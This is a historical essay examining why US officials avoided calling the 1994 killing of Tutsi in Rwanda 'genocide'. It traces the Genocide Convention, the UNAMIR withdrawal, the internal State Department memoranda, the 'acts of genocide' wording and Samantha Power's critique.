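# The United States' avoidance of the word "genocide" during Rwanda in 1994

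## The killing in Rwanda and the treaty that defined genocide

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in the government, army and militias of Rwanda, in central Africa, killed at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. For much of that time the United States government avoided calling the killing genocide. *The US and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994* (Ferroggiaro, 2001) used declassified documents to establish that the Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, authorised his officials on 21 May to say that "acts of genocide" had occurred, but did not publicly call the killing genocide until 10 June. Some officials had worried in writing that the word could commit the government to do something. Whether they were right to worry depends on what was happening in Rwanda, what the 1948 treaty on genocide requires, and why Washington wanted to stay out.

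### Hutu, Tutsi and the Rwandan Patriotic Front

Local administrative records from 1987 put Rwanda's population at about 89 per cent Hutu and 10.6 per cent Tutsi, with a very small third group, the Twa. Identity cards stated each person's group. A Hutu revolution between 1959 and 1962, around the time of independence, drove tens of thousands of Tutsi into neighbouring countries. Juvénal Habyarimana, the Hutu president from 1973, brought in ethnic quotas to reduce the Tutsi share of school places and government jobs.

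The Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF) grew out of that exile. Its leaders were mostly Tutsi who had grown up abroad. Reydams recounts that its armed wing invaded from Uganda in October 1990. Three years of fighting and negotiation ended on 4 August 1993 with the Arusha agreement, which required Habyarimana to share power with the RPF and the opposition parties. Extremists in his army and government bitterly opposed it. In October the UN Security Council created UNAMIR, a peacekeeping mission of about 2,500 troops, to help carry out the agreement. The Council gave it a weaker mandate than the Secretary-General had proposed, and left out the task of recovering illegal arms.

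The UN received warnings before the genocide began. In August 1993 a UN human rights investigator, Waly Bacre Ndiaye, reported that attackers were singling out Tutsi solely for their ethnicity, and he discussed whether the word genocide might apply. On 11 January 1994 UNAMIR's commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, cabled New York about an informant, a militia trainer who had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. Dallaire planned to raid an arms cache the informant had described, but UN headquarters refused permission.

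### The course of the killing

On the evening of 6 April 1994 attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane as it approached Kigali, killing him and the president of Burundi. Within an hour soldiers and militiamen were putting up roadblocks. The next day the Presidential Guard murdered the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, along with other politicians who might have resisted, and Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers who had been protecting her. In January the informant had described a plan to kill Belgian soldiers so that Belgium would withdraw its troops.

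About 2,000 people had taken shelter with Belgian troops at a technical school in Kigali. On 11 April, after French soldiers had evacuated the foreigners, the Belgians left too, and Rwandan soldiers and militia waiting outside massacred many of the people who remained. The United Nations independent inquiry of 1999, which interviewed survivors of the massacre, found that the foreign troops who flew in that week had come to evacuate expatriates.

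The death toll climbed fast. Belgium's foreign minister spoke of 20,000 dead on 12 April. By 29 April the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, was using an estimate of 200,000, which would mean roughly 9,000 killings a day over the first three weeks. His report of 31 May gave a range of 250,000 to 500,000. These were guesses made from a distance, but if they were roughly right, a large part of the killing was over before Christopher authorised any use of the word "genocide".

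No outside force stopped the killing. The RPF had resumed the war when the massacres began, and it took Kigali on 4 July. A French force had entered with the Security Council's approval on 22 June and set up a protected zone in the south-west. It saved tens of thousands of Tutsi, in Ferroggiaro's judgement, and also let many of the organisers escape. The RPF held the rest of the country by 18 July, and a new government took office the next day.

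The death toll is still disputed. Most scholars estimate it by subtracting the number of Tutsi who survived from the number who lived in Rwanda beforehand, and both numbers are uncertain. *Numbers*, part of Human Rights Watch's 1999 history of the genocide, subtracts 150,000 survivors from a population of 657,000, projected from the 1991 census, to reach 507,000 Tutsi dead, about 77 per cent of the Tutsi population. But the census probably undercounted Tutsi, because some had registered as Hutu to escape discrimination. *How Many Died in Rwanda?* (Verpoorten, 2020) instead uses local records, which raise the starting population to about 812,000. With 150,000 to 250,000 survivors, that gives a toll of 562,000 to 662,000 Tutsi. *Contested counting* (McDoom, 2020) also checks the census against local records but reaches a lower range of 491,000 to 522,000.

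The UN inquiry put the number of people killed at approximately 800,000. That matches a UN expert's estimate, which according to Human Rights Watch included deaths from every cause in those months. In a 2000 census, the Rwandan government counted 1,074,017 victims and classed nearly 94 per cent of them as Tutsi. That is more Tutsi than lived in Rwanda by Verpoorten's estimate, and Reydams argues that the official toll is roughly double the real one. The RPF also killed civilians. A 1994 investigation estimated that it killed 25,000 to 45,000 people between April and August, probably including some who died in combat.

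### The Genocide Convention

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish lawyer who lost 49 relatives in the Holocaust, coined "genocide" in 1944 from the Greek *genos*, a race or people, and the Latin *-cide*, killing. He then campaigned for a treaty, and the UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide on 9 December 1948. It came into force in January 1951.

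Under Article II of the Genocide Convention, any of five acts is genocide if the perpetrator means to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, "in whole or in part". The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions of life meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, and forcibly transferring its children to another group.

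The treaty's list of protected groups omits political groups, because several of the governments that negotiated the text did not want it to cover their own conduct. The killing of Tutsi in Rwanda for being Tutsi can meet the definition of genocide. The extremists also murdered many Hutu for supporting the opposition or the peace agreement, but those murders do not by themselves meet the definition, however many there were.

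Genocidal intent is hard to establish. *By Any Other Name*, Buchwald and Keith's 2019 study of how the US government has decided when to use the word "genocide", explains that perpetrators seldom announce that they mean to destroy a people, so others must usually infer it from what they do. International courts set a high standard for that inference. The International Court of Justice has held that a pattern of conduct proves intent only if no other reasonable explanation fits, and that wanting to drive a group out of an area is not the same as wanting to destroy it. A government can use the word publicly without meeting a court's standard of proof, though Buchwald and Keith add that other countries may give its judgment less weight if its standard is much lower.

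The definition also leaves open how large a "part" of the group must be. When the US Senate consented to the treaty, it recorded its understanding that this means a substantial part. US law defines a substantial part as one so large that its loss would destroy the group as a viable entity within the country. The killers in Rwanda murdered about three quarters of the Tutsi, so this requirement was never a serious obstacle to calling the killing genocide.

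Crimes against humanity are easier to establish than genocide because they require proof of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, but not of intent to destroy a group. Most acts of genocide would also qualify as crimes against humanity, so an official unsure about intent in April 1994 still had a grave legal term available.

Two articles deal with what other states should do. In Article I the parties "undertake to prevent and punish" genocide, and lawyers dispute how far this duty to prevent reaches beyond a state's own territory. Article VIII says that any party "may call upon the competent organs of the United Nations" to take whatever action they think appropriate to prevent and suppress "acts of genocide". It permits states to do this but sets no deadline and requires no response. The phrase "acts of genocide", which US officials adopted in May 1994, was therefore already in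 the treaty, where its meaning is no weaker than that of "genocide".

The United States ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988, two years after the Senate gave its consent and forty years after the General Assembly adopted the treaty. The killing in Rwanda began less than six years later.

### Why Washington wanted to stay out

In early October 1993, US soldiers operating alongside a UN mission in Somalia died in a battle in Mogadishu, the capital. Within days, the Security Council voted to create UNAMIR. The political controversy over Somalia was still going on when Habyarimana visited Washington that month, and it shaped how US officials saw the crisis in April 1994. Ferroggiaro (2004), in *The U.S. and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994*, writes that they wanted to avoid the UN authorising a new force without the means to make it work or, worse, the United States having to rescue a failed UN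 mission.

Many members of Congress were hostile to UN peacekeeping and had strongly criticised the administration's attempt to write a policy on it. The White House circulated that policy, Presidential Decision Directive 25 (PDD-25), on 3 May 1994, after more than a year of preparation. It set three sets of conditions for US participation in peace operations, depending on how deeply the country would be involved. The directive came out twelve days after the Security Council voted to shrink UNAMIR, so it cannot have determined that vote. But the reluctance behind the directive was much older, and Richard Clarke, who ran the policy review, also headed the group that dealt with peacekeeping in Rwanda.

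Few in Washington thought Rwanda mattered to US interests. On 11 April, five days into the killing, Pentagon analysts wrote that if the peace process failed, "hundreds of thousands of deaths" would follow, and that the United States would not get involved until peace had returned. Congressional leaders did not press for greater involvement, but the House subcommittee on Africa and a few individual members did. Among them were Senators Paul Simon and James Jeffords, who wrote to President Bill Clinton on 13 May asking for a larger UNAMIR with a new mandate. On 7 June Clinton told French journalists that relief aid was "about all we can do at this time", and listed US commitments in Korea, Europe, Bosnia and Haiti.

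Most of the daily work fell to officials below cabinet rank. The people who mattered most were these:

| Office | Official | Part in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Warren Christopher, Secretary of State | Decided what officials could say about genocide |
| State Department | Peter Tarnoff, Under Secretary for Political Affairs | Approved instructions for the Security Council talks in May |
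| State Department | George Moose, Assistant Secretary for African Affairs | Headed the Africa bureau |
| State Department | Prudence Bushnell, Moose's deputy | Ran the department's Rwanda working group and urged Rwandan officers to stop the killing |
| State Department | John Shattuck, Assistant Secretary for human rights | Argued in May for a larger UNAMIR |
| US mission to the UN | Madeleine Albright, ambassador | Represented Washington in the Security Council |
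| Pentagon | William Perry, Secretary of Defense | Set up a Rwanda task force, on 13 May |
| Pentagon | Frank Wisner, Under Secretary for Policy | Advised against jamming the radio station that was inciting the killers |
| White House | Anthony Lake, National Security Adviser | Chaired the cabinet-level committee |
| White House | Sandy Berger, Lake's deputy | Chaired the committee that reviewed US positions on peacekeeping |
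| White House | Richard Clarke, National Security Council staff | Led on peacekeeping, with Susan Rice working under him |

The National Security Council had two staff members for all of Africa and nine for Europe and the former Soviet Union. The United States had no diplomats in Rwanda after its embassy in Kigali closed on 10 April.

### The withdrawal of UNAMIR

Belgium announced on 12 April that it was pulling out its troops, the best equipped in the mission. It did not want to leave alone, and its diplomats lobbied Security Council members to withdraw the entire force. On 13 April, Nigeria proposed strengthening UNAMIR instead.

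The United States sided with Belgium. On 15 April the State Department instructed its diplomats in New York to oppose any effort to keep UNAMIR in Rwanda, three days after the department's intelligence analysts warned that a sudden withdrawal could lead to "a bloodbath". In the Council that day the US delegation first said it would accept only a withdrawal, then indicated that it could accept a small remaining force. By about 21 April Moose and a colleague were telling the department's second-ranking official that UNAMIR was protecting 12,000 people in Kigali and that the United States should not advocate abandoning them.

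Leopold (1994) reported for Reuters in *UN Council to reduce Rwanda peacekeepers to 270* that the Council voted unanimously that evening to cut the force, which had once numbered 2,500, to about 270. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 912 (1994)*, the remaining troops were to seek a ceasefire, help with relief where they could, and monitor events, including the safety of civilians sheltering with them. Rwanda held a Council seat that year, so a representative of the government doing the killing sat through the discussions.

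Washington was not alone in this. Britain cited Somalia as evidence that conditions could quickly turn dangerous, and even Nigeria gave up on reinforcement for lack of support. With total withdrawal under discussion, Dallaire asked on 19 April to keep at least 250 people. It is less clear whether a stronger UNAMIR could have stopped the massacres. The United Nations inquiry concluded that a force of 2,500 should have been able to stop or at least limit them, but also that the mission in April was short of trained troops and working equipment and no longer functioned as a coherent whole. The Council reversed itself in May and authorised 5,500 troops, most of whom arrived only after the killing had ended.

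### The later findings of genocide

On 1 July the Security Council asked for a Commission of Experts to examine the evidence. Its three members, from Togo, Guinea and Mali, spent almost three weeks in Rwanda and neighbouring countries. Boutros-Ghali passed on their conclusions in the United Nations' *Letter dated 1 October 1994 from the Secretary-General* (1994). The commission found that people on both sides of the war had committed crimes against humanity. It also found that Hutu perpetrators had carried out planned and systematic "acts of genocide" against the Tutsi, and that these acts "constitute genocide" under Article II. It treated the two expressions as describing the same crime. It found no evidence that Tutsi forces had killed with the intent to destroy the Hutu as a group.

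In November the Council set up an international criminal tribunal for Rwanda, whose mandate used the Convention's definition of genocide. The tribunal later determined that the mass killing of Tutsi in 1994 was genocide.

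## What US officials said and wrote about the word, April to June 1994

### Bosnia and the phrase "acts of genocide"

The phrase US officials used for Rwanda in May 1994 came from an argument about Bosnia the year before. Bosnian Serb forces had been expelling, imprisoning and killing Bosnian Muslims since the spring of 1992, and some members of Congress and lower-level officials wanted the State Department to call it genocide. Buchwald and Keith, whose study for the Simon-Skjodt Center for the Prevention of Genocide covers both countries, describe a series of hedged answers by Christopher. At his confirmation hearing he spoke of "near genocidal, or perhaps genocidal conditions". By the spring of 1993 he was telling Congress that the atrocities were "tantamount to genocide", or that some of the acts "could constitute genocide".

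The State Department was already more careful with the word "genocide" than with other grave legal terms. In December 1992 Christopher's predecessor, Lawrence Eagleburger, told a conference in Geneva that crimes against humanity had occurred in the former Yugoslavia, and he named three Serb leaders, including Slobodan Milosevic, as responsible. By his own account he decided to do so on the way there, after talking to the writer Elie Wiesel, and apparently without a long memorandum beforehand. He did not use the word "genocide", although two officials had argued in a formal dissent that the Serbs were committing it. Eagleburger indicated that he found their case persuasive but left the decision to the incoming Clinton administration.

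Frank McCloskey, a congressman from Indiana, repeatedly asked the State Department whether "ethnic cleansing" in Bosnia met the legal definition of genocide. In April 1993 Secretary of State Warren Christopher promised to find out. The department's Bosnia desk officer drafted a reply stating that ethnic cleansing included "actions that meet the international definition of genocide", but Christopher and his senior staff did not approve it, and McCloskey got no answer. In June another senior official, Tim Wirth, mistakenly told McCloskey that the department had already called the killing genocide, and promised to send him a statement that did not exist.

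"Acts of genocide" may have begun as an improvised answer. Jim Hooper, one of the dissenting officials, told Buchwald and Keith about a meeting that spring at which someone asked Christopher whether the Serb atrocities were genocide. Christopher turned to Samuel Lewis, his head of policy planning, who hesitated and said they probably were "acts of genocide". If Hooper remembered correctly, Christopher seemed to embrace the distinction before anyone had worked out what it meant. But Hooper was recalling the meeting many years later, and Buchwald and Keith say that the origin of the phrase is not entirely clear.

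On 1 October 1993 Christopher's staff offered him the phrase "acts of genocide" as a compromise, and he approved it for Bosnia. Then McCloskey published an article in *The New York Times* on 24 October calling on him to resign, and Christopher withdrew his approval. McCloskey later called this "an unconscionable act of pique". The State Department sent the wording to Congress in mid-November after all, and in January 1994 used it in the Bosnia section of its annual human rights report.

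Before the killing in Rwanda began, the State Department had already accepted stronger language in UN resolutions than the cautious wording it gave its own spokesmen. In December 1992, US diplomats supported a General Assembly resolution that equated ethnic cleansing with genocide, although no US official would say so directly. A former official told Buchwald and Keith that in February 1993 Christopher's staff asked him to let the United States support a text in the UN Commission on Human Rights that quoted the resolution's language.

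### The last three weeks of April

Officials discussed the word among themselves within a week of the first killings. David Scheffer, then an adviser to Albright, recalled in his memoir a meeting on 12 April at which officials talked about "acts of genocide" but were not prepared to conclude that "genocide" was occurring. He told them that this was "a distinction without a meaningful difference for the public".

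Intelligence analysts soon used the word in writing. Buchwald and Keith cite two documents as signs that the government recognised early that the killings might be genocide: the CIA's National Intelligence Daily of 23 April and a State Department intelligence report of 26 April titled "Rwanda: Genocide and Partition". But the analysts had not settled what the killers intended. On 29 April the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the plan appeared to be "to wipe out any RPF ally or potential ally" (quoted in Ferroggiaro). That describes a political purge, which the Genocide Convention does not cover, as much as an attempt to destroy an ethnic group.

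White House staff wrote about Rwanda in other terms. According to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1994), Lake met Monique Mujawamariya, a Rwandan human rights monitor, on 22 April. The statement named four Rwandan military leaders and called on them to end the violence. Three days later Donald Steinberg, who handled Africa on the National Security Council staff, sent his colleagues a list of what the US government was doing. In this note, *USG Actions on Rwanda*, Steinberg (1994) complained of press stories suggesting that Washington was idle while "the blood-letting in Rwanda rages". He listed efforts to arrange a ceasefire, $15 million in new relief funds for Burundi and Rwanda, and the White House statement, which a US envoy had read aloud to both sides at the peace talks. He reported that the RPF's representatives smiled and the Rwandan government's "blinked". Steinberg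 conceded that these steps were not enough. He did not use the word genocide in the note.

On 28 April a reporter at the State Department's daily briefing asked whether the killing in Rwanda could be genocide. Christine Shelley, the department's spokeswoman, replied that the term had "a very precise legal meaning, although it's not strictly a legal determination". She added, without giving examples, that there were "other factors in there, as well", and said the department needed to know as much as possible about the facts before using the term. Democracy Now!'s 2014 broadcast *Refusing to Call It Genocide* includes footage of part of the exchange.

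That same day, one of her colleagues had written a memorandum, quoted by Buchwald and Keith, on whether Rwanda was "genocide" within the meaning of the 1948 Convention. The colleague warned that using the word could raise a "political expectation" of US action, which was why Christopher had personally decided whether to apply it to the former Yugoslavia. This is the clearest internal account of how the department handled a genocide determination, the government's official statement that genocide has occurred. Officials sent the question to the Secretary because of what the public might expect afterwards, as well as because the law was difficult.

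Also on 28 April, Prudence Bushnell spoke to Colonel Théoneste Bagosora, a senior official in Rwanda's defence ministry whom Ferroggiaro describes as the coordinator of the genocide. According to the US summary of their conversation, quoted in The Independent's *America 'in touch with genocide suspect' as UN force left Rwanda*, she told him that in the eyes of the world his army was "aiding and abetting civilian massacres". She accused him of a crime without using the word "genocide", and was far more direct in private than Shelley was with reporters that day.

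The Security Council was meanwhile negotiating a statement, and some members wanted it at least to allude to genocide, to convey how grave the situation was. *RPF did not start a unilateral ceasefire* (1994), the France Génocide Tutsi archive's catalogue entry for a document of 26 April, records that the US suggested Rwanda's ambassador forward to his government an appeal to stop the massacres and "the killing off of Tutsis". The statement that the Council adopted on 30 April recalled that killing members of an ethnic group with the intention of destroying the group in whole or in part was a crime punishable under international law. This wording follows the definition of genocide in Article II of the Genocide Convention, but the statement did not use the word.

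Oxfam, the British aid organisation, issued a press release on 28 April describing the killing as genocide, according to Kwibuka's *28 April 1994*, an entry in a Rwandan commemorative chronology. On 3 May the US Committee for Refugees urged the government to "declare formally" that the massacres were genocide, which it thought would prepare the ground for forceful international action. The Vatican asked the United States to join a public statement using the word and calling for concerted action to stop the killing. Those who pressed for the word expected it to create pressure to act, and the memorandum of 28 April reflected the same expectation.

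### The Pentagon paper of 1 May

The most often quoted sentence about this episode comes from a Pentagon discussion paper of 1 May. The paper records a meeting of the officials who dealt with Rwanda from day to day: specialists in African affairs, refugees, public affairs and special operations, and planners from the Joint Staff. Ferroggiaro describes it as full of cautions against committing the United States to action. On genocide, it says, "Be Careful. Legal at State was worried about this yesterday", and adds that a genocide finding "could commit USG [the US government] to 'do something'".

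Democracy Now! attributed this line to the State Department, but it comes from a Pentagon paper recording a worry that Pentagon staff had picked up from State Department lawyers. According to the State Department's memorandum of 28 April, the word could raise a political "expectation" that the government would act. In the Pentagon paper, written three days later, a finding could "commit" the government to act, which sounds more like a legal obligation. The lawyers may have said something stronger on 30 April than their department had put in writing, or the Pentagon staff may have heard it that way. Either way, the paper is good evidence of what working-level officials feared, but it contains no order to avoid the word, and the officials at that meeting had no authority to give one.

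Other Pentagon staff used the word in secret. On 9 May the Defense Intelligence Agency reported that the Presidential Guard had begun systematically executing prominent Tutsi and moderate Hutu almost immediately after Habyarimana's death, and that high-level members of the interim government were directing the violence. It said the army was pursuing a genocide "to destroy the leadership of the Tutsi community". By then the massacres had reached far beyond Tutsi leaders, so this description understated the crime. But the report shows that US analysts could distinguish the organised murder of civilians from the war between the army and the RPF.

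### How Christopher reached his decision in May

In May 1994 Canada was calling for a special session of the UN Commission on Human Rights in Geneva, and any resolution the commission passed was likely to mention genocide. So on 13 May the US mission in Geneva asked Washington for "prompt guidance" on whether US diplomats could apply the word to the massacres.

The State Department had helped to bring about the special session. US diplomats held talks about it in Paris on 9 and 10 May, according to a cable in the online archive France Génocide Tutsi. In a report to Christopher after the session, Shattuck (1994), in *UN Human Rights Commission*, wrote that the United States had "worked behind the scenes" to make sure that it took place. He wanted a result that other governments would not see as "made in the USA".

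Officials had a first memorandum ready by 16 May. In it, they asked Christopher to let the department say that "genocide has occurred". A legal analysis and one from the intelligence bureau accompanied the memorandum.

Joan Donoghue, the department's assistant legal adviser for African affairs and later president of the International Court of Justice, wrote the legal analysis. She found "little question" that the acts listed in the treaty's definition had occurred. She also found that most of the dead were Tutsi civilians, members of an ethnic group. She was slightly more guarded about intent, usually the hard part of the definition, writing that acts had "apparently been committed with the requisite intent" against the Tutsi as a group. She added that the exact number of deaths was "not critical to this analysis". In the version that went to Christopher, the lawyers found a "strong basis"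 for the conclusion and wrote that the part of the Tutsi population under attack could "readily be considered substantial".

As Buchwald and Keith observe, the State Department's lawyers did not discuss in 1994 whether Hutu and Tutsi were distinct ethnic groups, so that question cannot explain the department's slowness. The UN tribunal for Rwanda later treated it as a serious conceptual question before deciding that the groups were distinct.

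The intelligence analysis came from Toby Gati, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau. She reported "substantial, circumstantial evidence" that senior members of the Rwandan government and army were implicated in widespread, systematic killing. The RPF, by contrast, did not appear to have committed genocidal atrocities. Her analysts labelled the subject "Geneva Convention Violations", after the treaties on the conduct of war, but they were clearly assessing genocide. Ferroggiaro dates the document to about 18 May. France Génocide Tutsi lists it under both 9 and 18 May, so a version may have existed before the request for guidance came from Geneva.

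Gati cited humanitarian organisations' estimates of 200,000 to 500,000 dead. In the version adapted for history teaching in Origins' *Sources Template*, her analysts add that they think the higher figure is exaggerated. Emily Willard of the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains and publishes government records, told Democracy Now! that officials had blacked out a similar sentence when they first released the document containing it. Doubt about the death toll did not affect Donoghue's legal conclusion, which did not depend on the total.

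Neither analysis gave Christopher a reason to refuse the plain word "genocide", but the final memorandum, "Has Genocide Occurred in Rwanda?", no longer asked him to approve it. George Moose, John Shattuck, Douglas Bennet (head of the bureau for international organisations) and Conrad Harper (the department's chief lawyer) wrote the memorandum and sent it to him through Peter Tarnoff and Tim Wirth. Buchwald and Keith date it 20 May; Ferroggiaro dates both the memorandum and Christopher's decision 21 May.

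Nobody has fully established how the request changed between the two versions. The officials agreed on a compromise before submitting the final text, so they did not record their disagreements in it. Many other papers stayed secret for a long time. Willard said in 2014 that the government had not yet declassified National Security Council records of some of the key discussions, and the Clinton Library (2026) was still releasing peacekeeping papers from the council's files in January 2026.

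The memorandum gave practical reasons for saying something. The United States needed to be able "to press for a strong resolution condemning the violence". The department had used "acts of genocide" for Bosnia and ought to be consistent. If officials kept avoiding the "genocide label", they would lose credibility with human rights groups and the public, some of whom "may question how much evidence we can legitimately require". The lawyers also advised that no particular legal consequences would follow for the United States. Christopher approved two different wordings, one for spokesmen and a freer one for diplomats voting on UN resolutions. Over the next few days his officials used weaker language than either:

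| Date in May | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | First request to Christopher | "genocide has occurred" |
| 20 or 21 | Christopher's authorisation for spokesmen | "acts of genocide have occurred" |
| 20 or 21 | Christopher's authorisation for delegations at UN meetings | could support resolutions stating that "genocide" had occurred |
| 24 | Instructions to the US delegation in Geneva | "possible acts of genocide" |
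| 26 | Shattuck's summary of the US view | "acts of genocide may have occurred" |

The instructions of 24 May allowed the delegates in Geneva to accept a text stating that some of the killings were genocide, but not to agree that all of them were or that any particular incident was. The delegates were also to say that the United States was waiting for a UN investigator's findings before deciding whether "acts of genocide" had occurred at all, although Christopher had already decided that question. Buchwald and Keith point out that nothing in Christopher's authorisation, or in the legal and factual analysis behind it, required this retreat.

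The session ended on 25 May with a resolution that no government opposed. The commission appointed René Degni-Ségui, a law dean from Ivory Coast, to report within four weeks on violations of international humanitarian law, "including acts of genocide". According to Shattuck, the commission had never before formally taken on a war crimes investigation. He described the outcome to Christopher as "a major victory" for US human rights policy. In his memoir, years later, he wrote that he had been "sickened by this debate over terminology" and that the strongest country in the world had taken two months "to conclude the obvious". Neither account is neutral evidence of what he thought that week, because he had reason to stress success when reporting to his superior and his own unease when writing a memoir after a catastrophe.

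White House officials were also asking about the word. On 26 May Alan Kreczko, a lawyer on the National Security Council staff, answered a query from Steinberg. He wrote in an email, now in the Clinton Library, that a genocide finding would not legally oblige the United States to act but would increase "political pressure to do something".

### From the briefing of 10 June to the Senate hearing of 30 June

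On 10 June Douglas Jehl reported on the front page of *The New York Times* that the administration had told spokesmen not to describe the killings as genocide, even though some senior officials believed they were. The administration was "trying to avoid the rise of moral pressure" to stop the killings, he wrote. The State Department and the National Security Council had drafted guidance telling spokesmen to say only that "acts of genocide may have occurred", which was weaker than what Christopher had approved three weeks earlier.

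Reporters asked Shelley about this at that day's briefing. She said the department had "every reason to believe that acts of genocide have occurred", which was closer to Christopher's authorisation than to the guidance Jehl had described. Alan Elsner of Reuters asked, "How many acts of genocide does it take to make genocide?" Shelley said she was not in a position to answer. He then asked whether she had instructions never to use "genocide" without "acts of" in front of it. She acknowledged that she had guidance and said officials were trying to use certain formulations consistently.

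Shelley looks evasive in the broadcast clips, and she was, but nobody had given her a good answer to Elsner's question. Buchwald and Keith found several reasons for the phrase in the department's internal papers, and these changed over time. She could repeat the wording, but to explain it she would have had to invent a distinction or tell reporters that her superiors were worried about pressure.

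That evening, 65 days after the attack on Habyarimana's plane, Christopher was in Istanbul with the Russian foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev. A reporter asked Christopher directly whether the events in Rwanda were genocide. He said that they were certainly "acts of genocide", which he thought was the operative legal term. He added that if there was "any particular magic in calling it genocide", he had "no hesitancy in saying that".

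Ferroggiaro and others treat this as the moment when the United States publicly called the killing genocide. The sentence was grudging, though, and the State Department did not immediately treat the matter as closed. After *The Washington Post* ran a similar front-page story on 11 June, noting that parties to the Convention must "prevent and punish" genocide, Christopher asked an aide in a note, "What are our obligations under this provision?" He had approved a memorandum covering the legal consequences three weeks before. Either he had not taken in that part of it, or he wanted to hear the answer again now that newspapers were covering the question.

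At the 13 June briefing, reporters asked a department spokesman which group in Rwanda was committing acts of genocide, and against whom. He referred them to the UN investigator. Gati and Donoghue had answered that question in May, as had every major human rights organisation. On 27 June, Christopher used "acts of genocide" again at a White House conference on Africa.

On 30 June, four days before the RPF took Kigali, he testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. After a passing reference to the terminology, he said that he wanted to "dispel this fog about the issue of genocide". He defended "acts of genocide" as the wording of the international treaties, but said he had "no hesitation in saying that there was genocide in Rwanda". He said the same of Bosnia, for the first time without qualification. He also told the senators that the United States was meeting its obligations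 to prevent and punish genocide, citing progress on the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. After that, officials generally dropped the words "acts of".

### What officials said "acts of genocide" meant

Between early 1993 and June 1994, US officials gave at least four explanations for preferring the longer phrase. Each makes a reasonable point about genocide, but officials could have made all of these points without the phrase.

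One explanation was that only some of the killings were genocide. The May memorandum referred to "some of the killings", and the instructions for Geneva set the same limit. This was accurate, since the extremists murdered many Hutu for their politics and soldiers on both sides died in battle. But genocide can occur in a country without every death there being part of it. The State Department had made this distinction in 1989 about Cambodia, where the communist Khmer Rouge killed vast numbers in the 1970s. Its deputy legal adviser, Michael Young, told Congress that the Khmer Rouge had committed genocide, and the department then explained in writing that much of the slaughter fell outside the definition because it was random or political. Officials could have said the same about Rwanda. Christopher's record on Bosnia also counts against this explanation. In April 1993 he turned down a draft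 stating that ethnic cleansing "includes actions" that were genocide, and he reportedly rejected similar wording that September, even though both versions were qualified in this way.

Guidance for spokesmen dated 16 June gave a different reason for the phrase, that it emphasised the responsibility of individuals for specific acts. The department was concerned with holding individuals to account, and five days later Donoghue (1994), in *Mechanisms for Holding Individuals Accountable for Events in Rwanda*, set out ways to do this for Moose and Bushnell. But genocide under the Convention is already a crime that individuals commit, so using the word alone does not accuse a whole group. Eagleburger had named individual leaders in 1992 without any special phrase. Three days before the guidance, the department's spokesman would not say which side the people responsible were on, which is odd if the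 purpose was to direct attention to them.

A third concern was to avoid a verdict on a country's leaders. This makes most sense for Bosnia. In January 1993 a State Department intelligence official wrote that there was no clear proof that Serb leaders had genocidal intent. But officials can say that genocide has occurred without naming anyone, and the statement could be true even if only low-ranking people had the necessary intent. The concern had much less basis in Rwanda. The Defense Intelligence Agency had reported on 9 May that high-level officials were directing the killing, and Gati had found evidence against senior figures in both the government and the army.

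Christopher explained the phrase "acts of genocide", in Istanbul and again in the Senate, by saying that the treaties use it. Press guidance for Bosnia in February 1994 had described it as a reminder that genocide consists of specific acts, such as killing, committed with intent to destroy a group. The Convention supports both explanations, but it also uses "genocide" on its own, both for the crime that states undertake to prevent and for the first of the offences they must punish. It gives no reason to use one term and refuse the other, and the guidance of 16 June conceded that the choice had "no legal significance".

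The phrase "acts of genocide" became suspect because officials had instructions to use it every time and could not say what would be wrong with "genocide" alone, not because it was evasive in itself. In 1993 the International Court of Justice ordered Yugoslavia to make sure that forces linked to it did not commit "any acts of genocide", and in 2004 the Security Council asked investigators whether "acts of genocide" had occurred in Darfur, in western Sudan. Buchwald and Keith note that nobody accused either body of equivocating. The State Department also had an ordinary bureaucratic reason to choose the phrase for Rwanda, because it had spent most of 1993 settling on that wording for Bosnia.

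## Three explanations of why the word was avoided

Participants and later writers explain the avoidance of "genocide" in three ways. Some say officials wanted to avoid the obligations that using the word would bring. Others say caution was reasonable during a war, when information was poor. A third group thinks Washington had already decided to stay out of Rwanda, so its choice of words followed from that policy and changed little. The explanations overlap, and several of the people involved have supported more than one.

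### Avoiding what the word would demand

The best-known accusation comes from Samantha Power, a journalist who had covered the war in Bosnia. In *Bystanders to Genocide*, Power (2001) used sixty interviews with US officials and hundreds of pages of newly released records to argue that they avoided the term "for fear of being obliged to act". In her account, most were convinced that they were doing all they could and should, but they also worked to suppress any demand to do more. She does not think they conspired to let the genocide happen.

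Power's argument depends on officials having known enough to use the word "genocide". Joyce Leader, the second-ranking diplomat at the US embassy in Kigali, told Power that by eight o'clock on the morning after the plane crash she knew killers were going door to door looking for Tutsi. Back in Washington, she told colleagues that three kinds of killing were under way: war, political murder and genocide. On 19 April Human Rights Watch estimated that 100,000 people had died and called for use of the word. Power concludes that any failure to understand came from "political, moral, and imaginative weaknesses", not a lack of information.

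She gives two reasons why officials feared the word. The legal one is that they thought using it would oblige the United States to act under the Genocide Convention. In a talk about her new book, reproduced in the Carnegie Council's *A Problem from Hell* (2002), she said that senior officials had wrongly read the Convention as demanding military intervention. In her view it required them only to take steps such as denouncing the killers, freezing their assets, jamming their radio or finding troops from other countries. But officials feared that anyone who used the word would "have to go the whole way". This explanation can hold even if officials were wrong about the law, as long as they believed they had a duty to intervene or were unsure enough not to want to test it.

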